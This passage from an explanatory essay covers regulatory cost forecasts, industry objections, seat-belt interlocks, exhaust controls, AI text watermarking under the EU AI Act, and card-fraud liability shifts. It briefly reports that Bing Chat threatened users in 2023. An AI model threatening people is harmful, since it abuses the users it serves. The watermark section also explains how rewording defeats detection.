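Those forecasts came from regulators, and there is less evidence about companies' own. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, describes a consulting firm's 1980 comparison of forecast and reported spending on pollution equipment. Forecasts by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but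 by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Part of that gap came from railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the rule and made it easier to bring low-sulphur coal east.

A company can overestimate costs without lying. Few firms will pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never take effect, so their analysts quote the price of equipment already on sale. People also adapt in ways that forecasters miss. Before the government set a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took precautions and destroyed three. Forecasts that are too low are also more likely to be corrected, because companies complain loudly about them, while nobody has much reason to complain about forecasts that are too high.

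The rest of the research gives advocates of regulation less support. For EPA and OSHA rules, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Some rules' total costs were lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than regulators had promised. Spending under OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, for instance, fell far below the forecast mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. *Presume Much*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports on a set of reviews which found that regulators had also overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules by at least 25%.

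When protests postpone a rule, engineers have more time to find cheaper methods, so a low final cost does not prove that immediate compliance would have been cheap. Some forecasts are also too low. The third brake light on American cars, for example, cost about twice what the government had predicted.

It is therefore reasonable to expect the true total cost to be lower than an industry's figure, but not to discount every figure by the same amount. A large discount is easiest to defend when a rule sets the result and lets companies choose the method. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends this flexibility, and notes that some rules also have escape hatches for costs that turn out much higher than expected. Offering one can help test an objection, since a company that sincerely fears ruinous costs should welcome it. For example, an audit law could let an AI lab release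 its model if the auditor missed a deadline, as long as the lab had given the auditor access on time.

### What the company says in private and what it does

A company's public objection is probably sincere if its internal papers repeat it, and probably a tactic if they contradict it. In 1959 a Dow scientist wrote to the chemical company B. F. Goodrich that breathing 500 ppm of vinyl chloride throughout the working week would cause "rather appreciable injury", according to papers published by EWG, an environmental campaign group. The legal limit was still 500 ppm in 1974. The letter discredits any assurance that this limit was safe, but it does not show that anyone privately thought a limit of 1 ppm would be affordable. Nvidia's reported private statement that it could track its chips is stronger evidence of a tactic, because it directly contradicts what its trade association claimed in public.

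A sincere belief can still be wrong. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company discussed car safety with President Nixon in the Oval Office, a meeting listed in the Nixon Library's *"Air Bag" Conversation*. Iacocca called shoulder harnesses and head rests "complete wastes of money", according to a transcript quoted by the Cry Wolf Project. He was lobbying, but may well have meant it. Seat belts cut the risk of death in a crash by about 45% for people in the front seats of cars, according to a 2004 report by the National Academies.

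A lack of incriminating documents proves little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning that an engineer who reports a design flaw by email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice will have no such documents, whatever its staff believe.

A company that already uses a tool can hardly claim that using it is impossible. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases, so it is harder for them to argue that a law requiring these would be too great a burden. But voluntary use can be easier than compulsory use. A chip maker may be able to locate a cooperative customer's chips and still fail to catch a smuggler trying to fool the check. If a company does not use a tool, that is weak evidence that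 the tool won't work, since some of the controls needed to meet OSHA's vinyl chloride limit were not in commercial use when the agency set it.

### Evidence and alternatives

Others can test an objection if the objector says what result would settle it. It is most useful if that result includes a number and a date. For instance, a chip maker might say it would accept location checks if fewer than one compliant chip in 10,000 failed them during a six-month trial. If no result would satisfy the objector, more research won't resolve the objection.

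This question can mislead when the company holds the evidence it asks for. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and management choices behind the threats. A company in that position could ask for better evidence of harm while withholding some of the best. But many honest critics have never worked out exactly what would persuade them.

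When a company offers a workable alternative, that suggests it objects to the method and not to the goal. But companies may also offer an alternative because it is weaker or years away. And a critic who shows that a device fails does not have to invent a better one.

Ford's alternative to the airbag was already available. In December 1970 the company urged the government to require a device that would stop a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their belts, and the next year it advertised the idea in magazines. The government took up the suggestion, and drivers hated the device.

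### The ignition interlock

From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required seat belt ignition interlocks on new cars without automatic protection such as airbags. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one trial that NHTSA had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars, about half of trips in cars with a warning buzzer and light, and 56% of trips in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

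The seat belt interlock raised belt use at first. In 19 American cities, about 67% of drivers wore belts in the 1974 models that had it, against 28% in the 1973 models that had only a buzzer and light. Then many owners disconnected it. The belts were clumsy, the sensors were unreliable, and a driver could not even idle the engine without buckling up. So many voters wrote to Congress that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. Congress banned the requirement about a year after it took effect.

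Olson's theory would not have predicted this, since millions of drivers with a small grievance each should have stayed quiet. But the interlock reminded every driver of the grievance on every trip, and writing a letter took little effort. The drivers who disconnected the interlock had also shown that their objections were sincere.

People who resisted the seat-belt interlock were right to object to the device, although many of them were wrong about belts. Its defenders can fairly say that it more than doubled belt use and must have saved lives, but much of that gain depended on owners leaving it connected. NHTSA could have tested it properly, waited for better sensors and let people move their cars a short distance unbelted.

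Congress then went too far the other way by also barring NHTSA from requiring any warning sound longer than eight seconds, a limit for which the National Academies found no scientific basis. In a 1976 study at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Congress also gave itself the power to reject any future requirement for restraints other than belts, according to a Transportation Department statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The backlash against the interlock thus made airbags harder to require. NHTSA did not complete a rule requiring stronger reminders until January 2025. It expects the rule to save about 50 lives a year once fully in force, but *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) has since postponed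 the deadlines for carmakers.

A tool that burdens users has to be intrusive enough to change what they do, but not so intrusive that they disable it or get it banned. A trial should therefore include people who own the product, because drivers, for example, are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own.

Among the AI tools, a watermark that readers can't see imposes little burden of this kind, but a location check could impose a heavy one if chips shut down when they failed it. A data-centre owner who lost a day's work to a false alarm would have the same valid complaint as a driver with a faulty seat sensor.

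### Waiting for more evidence on AI

A common objection to AI rules is that nobody has yet shown the harm they are meant to prevent. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, gives a more careful version. It argues that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that officials should demand strong evidence of a risk before they adopt a rule that commits them heavily. It calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. It also calls for researchers and officials to classify the risks and the possible policies, then plan which policies would suit which conditions.

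Casper and colleagues start from the premise that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and much of the research comes from people they employ or fund. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For example, a model's subtler biases are harder to count than its openly prejudiced statements. No data exist on an unprecedented disaster before it happens; the space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Waiting does not correct these distortions, because the companies that hold the missing evidence still have no reason to publish it.

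They also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry casts doubt on the science and then argues that it is too early to act. They find it in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show how little the language changes, they print three quotations with the subjects removed and ask readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a letter opposing SB 1047.

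The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves less than it seems to, because calls for more evidence read much the same whether or not they are justified. NHTSA should have heeded one in 1973. The historical examples are also all cases in which the doubters turned out to be wrong.

The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. The 2024 article had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine the article's argument closely, but they do not refute it. The dispute also looks more honest than the word "playbook" suggests. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp, and they thank Bommasani for discussions.

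The 2024 article does only moderately well at naming the evidence that would change its authors' minds. Casper and colleagues call its goals too vague to tell when researchers have met them, and point out that a public database of AI risks arguably met the first goal before the article appeared. A better answer would specify how large a marginal risk would justify each rule.

The two sides are closest on rules that produce information. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps supply the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals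 include registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting where computing clusters are.

Bommasani and co-authors also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a specific role. A slightly larger group argued in a 2025 follow-up in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Both sides therefore accept rules of this kind in principle, even if they would still argue over who should enforce them.

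By the same reasoning, an interpretability audit that ends in a report needs less prior evidence of danger than one that lets the auditor stop a release. A requirement to declare where chips are located needs less evidence than a requirement that chips stop working abroad. Watermarks are on the list of 15 but don't fit the definition well, since a provider has to change its product to add them.

Process rules still have costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of unnecessary registration paperwork practically negligible. That is plausible for a form, but less so for an independent risk assessment, especially for a small developer. They also concede that the resulting information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, but reply that this would happen only if people found it a convincing reason to act. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but the risk of stricter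 rules or lawsuits still gives a company a reason to fight a rule, even if it could easily afford the paperwork.

### Who supplies the evidence

Companies that want evidence-based policy would be more convincing if they also supplied most of the evidence, but in American public comments on AI, they don't. Tran and colleagues found that universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did in comments of the same length, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Businesses cited mostly websites. Trade associations cited about as little research as businesses did, but more than three times as many legal sources and over twice as many government documents. Companies and their associations may be dividing the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

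Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study of public health comments had found. About half of business comments did so at least once, but that share was not reliably different from those of other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. An official worried about one-sided evidence would therefore learn more by checking who wrote a cited source than by noting what kind of organisation sent the comment.

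The study argues that the thin evidence from businesses conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delaying tactic. The count alone can't establish that, because it did not record which policies each comment supported or whether the companies that cited least were the ones asking for more evidence. A company's best evidence may also be unpublished internal test results, which it cannot cite. In that case, officials would learn more from a rule requiring the company to disclose those results than from another request for comments.

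## Rules that bind every competitor, from car exhaust controls to AI watermarks

A rule that binds every competitor suits companies that would accept a safety tool but don't want to be the first to adopt it. Asking them to volunteer, or giving them more proof that the tool works, achieves little. Car makers in the 1960s and AI labs in the 2020s were at least partly in this position.

### Why neither lab moves first

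Suppose two AI labs sell similar chatbots and each earns 100 a year. If only one lab watermarks its text, some of its users switch to the other, so it earns 85 and its rival earns 115. If both watermark their text, users gain nothing by switching. Each lab then earns 103, because some schools and publishers that had avoided chatbots start buying them.

| | Lab B marks | Lab B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
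| Lab A marks | A earns 103, B earns 103 | A earns 85, B earns 115 |
| Lab A does not mark | A earns 115, B earns 85 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

Lab A earns more by not marking, whatever Lab B does. It earns 115 rather than 103 if B marks, and 100 rather than 85 if B doesn't. B faces the same figures, so neither marks and both earn 100, although each would earn 103 if both marked. A promise to each other wouldn't hold, since either lab could gain 12 by breaking it once the other had started marking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which is a collective action problem with two members.

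A law that fines a lab 20 for leaving its text unmarked makes marking the better choice. Not marking now earns A 95 if B marks and 80 if B doesn't, while marking earns 103 and 85. The fine has to exceed 15 for marking to be better whatever the rival does. With a fine of 13, A would mark if it expected B to obey (103 against 102) but not if it expected B to ignore the law (85 against 87). A weak rule can therefore work as long as each company believes the others are complying. Companies also allow for the chance of escaping punishment, so if regulators caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 30.

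Whether a law covers every competitor matters as much as the size of the fine. If the law bound only Lab A, A would have 85 while Lab B got 115, and A could fairly complain.

If both labs earned 97 instead of 103 when both marked, the rule would hurt them and they would probably lobby against it together. The public might still gain enough to justify the rule, but supporters could no longer argue that it helps the industry.

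### Exhaust controls before the Clean Air Act

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. A driver who paid extra for a cleaner engine still breathed the same air, because one car among millions made no difference. A carmaker that added exhaust controls when its competitors did not would have had a more expensive car and few extra buyers. In 1970, General Motors offered an emissions kit for older cars for about $20 and withdrew it because so few people bought it.

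In January 1969 the US Justice Department brought a civil antitrust suit, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of agreeing since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they shared patents without charge, so that none could profit by inventing a device first, and agreed on dates before which none would install one.

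One episode in California made the allegation plausible. The car makers had told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 California approved four devices from outside suppliers, and under state law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months the car makers announced they could have their own systems ready in time. James Krier and Edmund Ursin describe the episode in *Pollution and Policy* (1977).

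An agreement to wait doesn't fit the two-lab game, because companies that each do best by waiting don't need to promise one another to wait. They need a pact only if one of them might act first. In this case, a single maker with a working device could have brought a rule on all of them by showing regulators that every maker was able to fit one. If the allegation was true, the car makers feared that rule at least as much as they feared losing customers.

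Nobody proved the allegation in court. The companies settled in September 1969 without admitting anything, and a judge approved the terms the following month. They had to end the alleged arrangement, license their existing pollution-control patents free of charge to anyone who asked, and stop making joint statements to regulators about emission standards unless the regulators authorised them. The companies could fairly say that sharing patents also spreads good ideas faster, though the pact's critics would reply that it results in fewer of them being developed.

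### The 90% cut and its moving deadlines

The settlement removed an obstacle, but it gave no car maker a reason to fit an expensive device. Congress supplied that reason in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The law required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than 1971 models did. No car in mass production came close to these limits. The law let car makers choose how to meet them. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law might stop car production altogether after 1 January 1975.

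Carmakers bound by a common rule no longer had to fear losing out to rivals, but they still had to pay for compliance, and they spent the next seven years asking for more time. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused a delay in 1972. An appeals court told him to reconsider, and in April 1973 he granted a one-year delay, with interim limits that were stricter in California. Congress added another year in 1974, and the EPA added a third in 1975 because it feared that the new exhaust equipment would give off sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress postponed the limit for unburnt fuel to 1980 and the limit for carbon monoxide to 1981. It also relaxed the eventual limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

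Catalytic converters nevertheless arrived on the original date, because the interim limits for 1975 were strict enough that about 85% of that year's new American cars had them. The converters turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Because they cleaned up the exhaust, engineers could tune engines for economy again, and the new cars used less petrol than the previous year's. The strict interim limits made the postponement much less damaging than it would have been without them.

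Converters also depended on a change in the fuel industry, because lead in petrol ruins them. The EPA therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. If the rules had covered only car makers, ordinary petrol would have ruined the converters they installed.

### The watermark OpenAI did not use

AI labs faced a problem much closer to the two-lab game. Claude's present watermark descends from a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched at OpenAI in 2022, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. OpenAI built a working version but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in August 2024, and in a blog post that month the software developer Simon Willison highlighted the survey results that best explained the delay.

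In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024). In OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users that same month, about 69% believed cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

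If that 30% had halved their use, ChatGPT would have lost about 15% of its business, the same loss as the lab that watermarks alone in the invented game. The true figure could have been much lower, since people often don't do what they tell surveys they will. Willison concluded that watermarking was both a competitive disadvantage and ineffective, because a determined cheat could choose another company's model. Four-to-one public support didn't help OpenAI commercially, since it came largely from people who would benefit from the watermark whichever chatbot they used.

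OpenAI also worried about users with innocent purposes, especially non-native English speakers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. OpenAI held back its own tool but did not stop anyone else from marking text, so this was not blocking.

Google's behaviour is harder to explain with the game. No law required it to watermark Gemini's text, but it has done so since 2024 with a method called SynthID, as Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* points out. One likely reason is that few users noticed. OpenAI had asked people to imagine a watermark they knew about, while Google's was invisible and received little publicity. Going first may therefore have been less damaging than OpenAI feared, at least for a company with as many other sources of income as Google.

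### Europe makes marking compulsory

The EU's AI Act was already law when the Journal's story appeared, but its marking rule, Article 50, would not apply for another two years. Article 50 requires the marks to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible but, unlike the Clean Air Act, sets no figure for how well they must work. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

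The code of practice that explains how to comply followed in June 2026. OpenAI took part in drafting it and publicly supported it. Anthropic and several other large AI developers signed in July, and the code had about 190 signatories in total. OpenAI had left its own watermark unused for years, and the two-lab game predicts that such a company will support a rule once it binds rivals too. OpenAI's support only weakly confirms that prediction, because a company might also support a code to gain influence over a law it couldn't avoid.

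On 11 August 2026, nine days after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. OpenAI followed with its own announcement on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, and would let business customers anywhere turn on the watermark for some models. By early December, just after the grace period for older systems ended, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support text watermarks, many of them older than the rule.

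The fine for breaking Article 50 may not be enough to deter companies on its own. It can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. Suppose the points in the two-lab game are sales and each lab makes a quarter of its sales in the EU. A lab that left its European text unmarked while its rival complied would gain 3 points (a quarter of 12), and the largest fine would take back about the same amount. If the lab expected to escape the fine half the time, it would expect to come out ahead by cheating. But regulators can also restrict a product that breaks the rules, and a lab shut out of the European market would lose far more than 3 points. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Apache's *EU AI Act and copyright*, so companies have little experience yet of how strict it will be.

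### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The choice still looks random to readers, but anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation.

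In Aaronson's scheme, the key gives each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and draws 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and draws 0.7. "Overcast" scores 0.31 and "grey" scores 0.41, so the model writes "grey". The key produces different numbers in other sentences, and over many sentences "overcast" wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

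The detector computes *r* for each word in the text. In text written without the key, *r* averages 0.5. The average is higher in watermarked text because a candidate with a high *r* is more likely to be chosen. If two candidates are equally likely, the chosen word's *r* averages 0.67. The average stays at 0.5 when only one candidate makes sense, because that word is chosen whatever its *r*. Text with only one correct wording, such as the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, therefore carries almost no watermark. Computer code usually carries a weaker watermark than prose.

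Other designs differ in how much they interfere with the model's choice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a method in which the key selects a set of "green" tokens before each word and the watermark slightly raises their probability. The detector then counts the green tokens. Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID, which belongs to the same family as Aaronson's scheme.

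OpenAI's method, textGrain, sorts the vocabulary into blocks, uses the key to score them, and favours blocks with high scores while keeping each word's overall probability the same. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain that it also leaves part of each choice to chance. Aaronson's scheme tends to give the same answer every time to the same prompt, and textGrain reduces that repetition.

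### How often the detector succeeds

OpenAI tested textGrain with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. Rijo reports that on psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. After a quarter of the words had been changed, it found the watermark in only 17% of passages. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

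A simplified calculation with Aaronson's scheme shows why length helps so much. Suppose marked text has an average *r* of 0.565, because the model has little choice over most words. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, the average exceeds 0.547 by chance about 1% of the time. A detector with that cut-off catches about 80% of marked passages. With 400 tokens, the average varies less, so a cut-off of 0.534 gives the same 1% rate of false alarms, and the detector catches about 98% of marked passages. Real passages vary in how predictable they are, which would help explain why OpenAI's second figure is a little lower.

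The same calculation helps to explain the steep fall after editing. Each word's number depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the words just after it. If each number depended on the two preceding words, changing a quarter of the words at random would leave only about 42% of the evidence, and detection in a 200-token passage would fall from 80% to about 16%. textGrain works differently, so it is partly luck that this estimate is close to OpenAI's 17%.

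Theory also suggests that OpenAI's design makes its mark harder to detect than Aaronson's in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of *n* tokens in which a fraction of about *n*^(−*p*) still carry the mark after editing, and the chance that the model picks any token other than the most likely one is about *n*^(−*q*). A larger exponent *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. As texts get longer, a detector can find textGrain's mark only if *p* + *q* is below ½. With Aaronson's scheme, it is enough for 2*p* + *q* to be below 1.

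If *q* is 0.4, the limit on *p* is 0.1 for textGrain and 0.3 for Aaronson's scheme. In a text of 10,000 tokens, roughly 40% of the marked tokens would have to survive with textGrain, but only 6% with Aaronson's scheme. These limits apply as texts grow infinitely long, so they are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting results for a particular essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the weakness to a detail of textGrain's construction and show that a method can preserve randomness without it. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but its documents include no figures for that comparison.

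### The objections and the replies

OpenAI gives missed watermarks and false positives as reasons for restricting its detector. False positives are a serious concern. If a university checks 10,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000, then at OpenAI's rates the detector flags 800 of those and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote, so about one flagged student in ten is innocent. If ChatGPT wrote only 100 of the essays, the detector flags 80 of them and 99 that students wrote, so most of the flagged students are innocent. Longer essays would allow a stricter cut-off with far fewer mistakes. Even so, a university should treat a positive result as a reason to talk to the student, not as enough evidence for punishment.

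The detector can also mislead when it correctly finds a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the detector may flag human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complained that the Act exempts proofreading, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. Article 50 waives the label if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Anthropic replied a day later that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, and that a few corrections may be too few to register. That is a good answer for light proofreading, but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word.

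The objection about non-native speakers is also strongest for translation. A scientist who drafts a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it will end up with a fully marked text, while a colleague who drafts in English will not. If journals treat the mark as a sign of cheating, they will penalize the first scientist for a legitimate use. It is mainly up to journals to prevent this, which they can do by asking how an author used AI before drawing conclusions. People often confuse this objection with a fault in detectors that judge writing style. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven such detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of English essays by people taking a language test. A watermark detector should not share this fault, because a writer's fluency has no connection with the secret key.

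The privacy objection has a better answer so far. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key holds any information about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Engineers could design a watermark that identifies the user, so a law that requires marking would be safer if it also banned such watermarks. Anyone who sends a text to a company's detector must also trust the company with it.

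Writers have objected most fiercely to the effect on prose. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) records that the technology writer John Gruber called it unacceptable to give up "an iota of clarity" for a hidden mark. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a page from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, so a model that writes "overcast" because of a key is not choosing the best word. The premise is true, but an unmarked model doesn't always choose the best word either. It already uses a random number to pick between "overcast" and "grey", and Claude's watermark only changes where that number comes from. The objection is stronger against the green-token method, which changes how likely the model is to pick each word.

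Companies supply most of the evidence on whether watermarking lowers the quality of AI text. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings, and a separate panel that compared answers side by side saw no difference either, according to Anthropic. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes The Verge's report that OpenAI's benchmark scores were similar with and without the mark. Benchmarks are a poor measure of style, and people rating answers could miss slightly duller prose. Independent tests with professional editors would be better evidence than further assurances from the companies.

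Masnick (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Act addresses a threat that never really materialised, and that it mostly burdens people who use the tools properly. This is partly right, because someone intent on deceiving can use a model that adds no watermark, while an honest user won't bother to avoid one. But much AI text comes from people who are neither careful nor determined, such as a seller who pastes in fifty product reviews, and watermarks can catch many of them.

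Teachers and editors may not need the labs' cooperation to detect AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors that look only at the writing. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of human texts while catching AI text accurately, and its performance largely held on passages under 50 words. That is better than OpenAI's published figures for its own watermark, although the tests used different texts. Pangram has to keep up with each new model, so its 2025 results may not hold for 2026 models. A watermark doesn't depend on AI writing badly or oddly, so it should keep working for longer as models improve.

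### What the rule has not secured

Outside the EU, the two-lab game still applies. OpenAI is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", as quoted in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, but says it does so because it has no lasting way to confine the mark to one region, and that it will keep looking at other approaches.

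Suppose again, using the invented figures, that a quarter of each lab's sales are in the EU. If both labs mark only there, each earns 100.75. If one marks everywhere and the other only in the EU, the first earns 89.5 and the second earns 112. On these figures, Anthropic would do better to copy OpenAI as soon as it could. The real penalty for marking everywhere may be smaller. Masnick links to a Business Insider report about Claude users who cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, but this does not show that many users left. If Anthropic keeps marking worldwide after it finds a way to stop, that will be good evidence that the first mover's loss was never as large as OpenAI's survey suggested.

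The rule has not given the public a text detector either. OpenAI considers applications for access from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and schools, and for some businesses that must check their own output. On the day the grace period ended, Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

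The labs guard their detectors and keys closely because a detector open to everyone would also help people who want to defeat the mark, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Even with open access, each key finds only its own company's mark, so a teacher who wanted to rule out AI would have to ask every lab, and still couldn't detect text from models that add no mark. A shared service that passed one query to all the labs would help, and could limit how many queries each person made. For images, however, OpenAI and Anthropic offer free public tools that check files for their marks.

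The third gap is display. Article 50 binds providers and deployers, but a social network that only hosts someone else's picture is usually neither, so the article does not oblige it to turn a hidden mark into a visible label. Watermarks depend on platforms as catalytic converters depended on petrol stations in 1974, but the EU has not yet written an equivalent of the unleaded petrol rule.

California has come closer to such a rule, though not for text. Its AI Transparency Act, which Governor Newsom signed in 2024, requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detector for them. An amendment in October 2025 moved the start of those duties from January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check uploaded files for standard provenance data and show users what they find. A platform can read this data without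 a secret from the company that made the file. To label watermarked text in the same way, it would need access to every lab's detector, which neither California nor the EU requires labs to grant.

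## Making those who refuse the tool pay for the harm

A government or an industry body can leave a safety tool optional but charge the cost of any harm to whoever could have prevented it with the tool. This is called a liability shift, and it works on companies that refuse a tool because someone else bears the harm. American shops were in that position for years while they kept accepting payment cards that criminals could easily copy.

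### When a shop buys a card reader

Suppose a new card reader costs a shop $300 a year and prevents $1,000 of fraud. The shop won't buy it while the bank covers the fraud, but it will if it has to cover the fraud itself, because the reader would then save it $700 a year. The bank could save the same amount by buying the reader for the shop, but a shop takes cards from hundreds of banks, and each would rather let another one pay.

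In general, a company adopts a tool when the tool costs less than the company's share of the harm it would prevent. This shop would buy the card reader once it bore more than 30% of the fraud losses.

A shop with only $200 of fraud a year would still decline, and rightly so, because the reader would cost more than it saved. A law requiring every shop to have a reader would make that shop waste $100 a year.

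### Why American shops kept the magnetic stripe

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copied data almost useless. By late 2012 there were 1.62 billion chip cards in 80 countries, and the United States was the last major country to switch, according to *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Figliola, 2015), a report for Congress. The United States had about a quarter of the world's card payments but half of the losses from card fraud.

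Most estimates put the cost of switching to chip cards at $6 billion to $8 billion. Merchants were likely to pay three-quarters of it but stood to gain little, because banks absorbed most of the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. Merchants paid mainly for fraud in online and telephone sales. Banks also had reasons to wait. A chip card cost them $1 to $4, against 25 to 50 cents for a striped one, and its chip was useless in a shop that couldn't read it. A court fight over debit card fees, which lasted until January 2015, also made some banks hesitate.

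### The rule of 1 October 2015

Governments in some other countries had pushed through the switch to chip cards, but in the United States the card networks did it by changing their own rules. Visa announced the new rule in August 2011 and MasterCard in January 2012. From 1 October 2015, if a bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip, the shop would pay for counterfeit fraud. If both had upgraded or neither had, the bank would generally pay as before. The industry site EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* stressed that this was not a mandate, since nobody would penalise a shop just for keeping its old equipment.

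The rule also dealt with the problem that cards and readers are useless without each other. Suppose that chip cards for the invented shop's customers cost the bank $100 a year. The yearly costs under the new rule are then:

| | Shop buys a reader | Shop keeps the old reader |
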